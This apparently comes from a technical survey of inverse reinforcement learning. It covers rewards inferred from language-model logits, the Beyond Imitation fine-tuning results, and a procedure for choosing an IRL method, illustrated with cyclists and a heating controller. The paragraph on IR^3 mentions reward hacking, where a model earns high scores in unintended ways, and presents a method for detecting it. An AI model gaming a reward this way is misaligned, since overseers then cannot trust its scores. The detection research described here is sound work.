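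$$\hat r(s,a) = \hat Q(s,a) - V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \alpha \log \sum_{a} \exp\left(\frac{\hat Q(s,a)}{\alpha}\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the weight of the entropy bonus. In an example with $\alpha = 1$ and a vocabulary of two tokens, A and B, their logits after the prompt are 2 and 0. After A, the logits for the second token, which is the last, are both 1. The value after A is $\ln(e + e) = 1.69$, so the reward for writing A is 2 − 1.69 = 0.31. The reward for the last token is its logit, 1, so the total is 1.31.

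Adding 5 to both logits after A leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, but A now earns −4.69 and the last token earns 6. The total is still 1.31. Next-token training therefore doesn't determine the reward of a single token, which is the same freedom as potential shaping. *LC-ERD* (2026) presents the logits as identical to the soft Q-function because the two optimisation problems have the same set of solutions, but that set contains infinitely many functions and the argument doesn't single one out.

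Li, Xu and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity and aim instead at comparing two responses to the same prompt. For a complete response, the rewards add up to

$$\alpha \log \hat\pi(\text{response} \mid \text{prompt}) + V(\text{prompt})$$

The last term is the same for both responses, so the method prefers whichever one the model is more likely to write.

Whether that is a good judgement depends on who the expert is. If the expert is the model itself, the policy is known exactly. Li, Xu and colleagues want the reward of the people who wrote the model's training text, and for that purpose the model is only an estimate fitted to demonstrations. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that the result assumes this text is nearly optimal. Under that assumption, a misconception that appears often enough in the text would earn a high reward.

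Their error theorem has the same dependence. Under the usual model of pairwise choice, the probability of preferring one response over another is off by at most $\alpha H \varepsilon/2$, where $H$ is the number of tokens and $\varepsilon$ is the largest error in any log-probability. With $\alpha = 1$, 500 tokens and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bound is 2.5, which is uninformative because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. Lowering the bound to 0.1 requires $\varepsilon = 0.0004$ in every context, including rare ones.

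Li, Xu and colleagues report that, in their experiments, the reward outperformed methods that prompt a language model to act as a judge and could surpass reward models trained on human preferences. They also prove that further training on this reward improves the worst-case bound on the model's loss, so that it grows with the length of the response instead of the length squared, though a smaller upper bound doesn't show that the loss itself is smaller. Any improvement has to come from the change in objective, because a model that maximised its own log-probabilities plus the original entropy bonus would end up with the same policy it started with.

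#### Using the reward for further training

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, tested what happens when a model trains on a reward of this kind. They fine-tuned four models on 100,000 example answers, saved a copy of each halfway through, and rewarded each token by

$$\hat r(s,a) = \log \pi_{\text{final}}(a \mid s) - \log \pi_{\text{halfway}}(a \mid s)$$

They then continued training on the same prompts with reinforcement learning. GPT-4o compared the new model's answers with those of the fine-tuned model. The table gives the share of comparisons the new model won on AlpacaEval, a set of instructions, counting each tie as half a win.

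| Model | Reward for each token | Same reward, paid only at the end | Each token, without the halfway copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 60.6% | 57.9% | 49.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 57.3% | 55.9% | 46.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 61.0% | 46.6% | 44.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 66.7% | 65.6% | 50.6% |

The last column uses the plain log-probability and shows no real gain over the fine-tuned model. Log-probabilities are never positive, so every extra token lowers the total. An answer of 10 tokens with probability 0.8 each scores −2.2, while one of 100 tokens with probability 0.95 each scores −5.1, even though the model is more confident about each token in the longer answer. Subtracting the halfway copy's log-probability removes most of this advantage for short answers.

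It also changes what the reward means. The reward that worked is the difference between the rewards implied by two stages of training, so it favours what the model learned in the second half of training. That may be a good training signal, but it is not the reward that IRL theory attributes to the demonstrators. The evidence is also limited to models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, evaluated by one automated judge.

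#### Other ways to question a model

*IR$^3$* (2026) compares a model before and after training on human feedback and looks for a reward that would explain the change. It trains a separate network to pick out the later model's response from a group of responses by the earlier one. This requires only samples, so it would also work without access to token probabilities. The method is meant to detect reward hacking, where a model earns a high score in unintended ways. The paper acknowledges the usual problem that different rewards can explain the same behavior. This matters for an audit because a harmless reward may fit as well as a worrying one.

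A language model can also score another agent's behaviour. *TOPReward* (2026) shows a vision-language model a video of a robot, states that the robot completes a given task, and uses the probability of the answer "True" as the reward. The method doesn't infer the robot's goal, because the prompt names the task. Wrapping the same prompt in a chat format can also make the score substantially worse.

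An experiment can involve a language model and still supply only demonstrations. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses worked examples by an unknown expert to learn how to score the steps of a solution. The learner is a language model that the researchers can query freely, but they have only examples from the expert, so the expert's policy is unknown.

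### A procedure for choosing a method

Five questions settle most of the choice. The answers can be combined freely, because each one concerns a different part of the problem.

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Can the states be listed? | Use a reward table, or features if data are scarce | Use features or a neural network, and check sampled states |
| Can the expert be queried in any state? | Compare its action with the alternatives, and test the reward at fresh states | Fit feature totals or the likelihood of the recordings, and test on held-out recordings |
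| Are the dynamics known, or is there a simulator? | Use any method that has to solve for policies | Learn a model, or use regressions on recorded next states |
| Is the expert nearly optimal? | Require its policy to be optimal, with a margin | Model its errors, or set a limit on its losses |
| Is the reward itself wanted? | Restrict its form, and find out which other rewards fit | Match the expert's feature totals, or copy its actions |

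The second answer is often a matter of degree. A person can answer some questions about hypothetical situations but not thousands, so an observer with a limited number of queries should use them on states where the candidate rewards imply different actions.

#### Cyclists in a growing network

Suppose a city wants to know how much cyclists value separate lanes before it builds more of them. It has GPS recordings of 3,000 trips on a network of 40,000 road segments. It can list the states and get the dynamics from the map, but it cannot query the cyclists. Cyclists take wrong turns and run errands, so the city should model their choices as random. Maximum-entropy IRL on a finite network suits this problem, as it did in the taxi study.

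The last question determines the form of the reward. The city wants the reward itself, because its plans will change the network. A separate reward for each segment might predict the recorded trips better, but it would give no value for a lane that doesn't exist yet. The observer should therefore use features that old and new segments share, such as slope, traffic and the type of lane. The recordings must also include trips on which a cyclist could choose between a separate lane and an ordinary road. Without such trips, the weight on separate lanes would come from the method's assumptions instead of the cyclists' choices.

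#### A heating controller

The owner of an office building wants to replace a boiler, which is controlled by a neural network, with a heat pump. The heat pump responds more slowly, so the owner needs to know how the old controller traded energy against comfort. Temperatures and weather forecasts are continuous, so the states can't be listed. But the owner can run the network on any input and still has the simulator in which it was trained, so recordings of the building would add little. This is the second setting, a known policy with an infinite state space.

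The sampled linear program applies, with energy use and deviation from a comfortable temperature as features. Energy use depends on the action, so the reward must too, but it is still linear in the two weights. Since only their ratio affects behaviour, the owner can compute the range of ratios under which the old controller's choices are optimal at the sampled states. If no ratio fits, the program finds a compromise by penalising violations, and the owner can check on fresh states how often the controller departs from it. A narrow range gives the owner a usable target for the heat pump, but if the range is wide, the owner has to decide how to weigh comfort against energy use.

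If the owner were keeping the boiler and wanted only the same behaviour, IRL would be unnecessary because the existing network could go on running.
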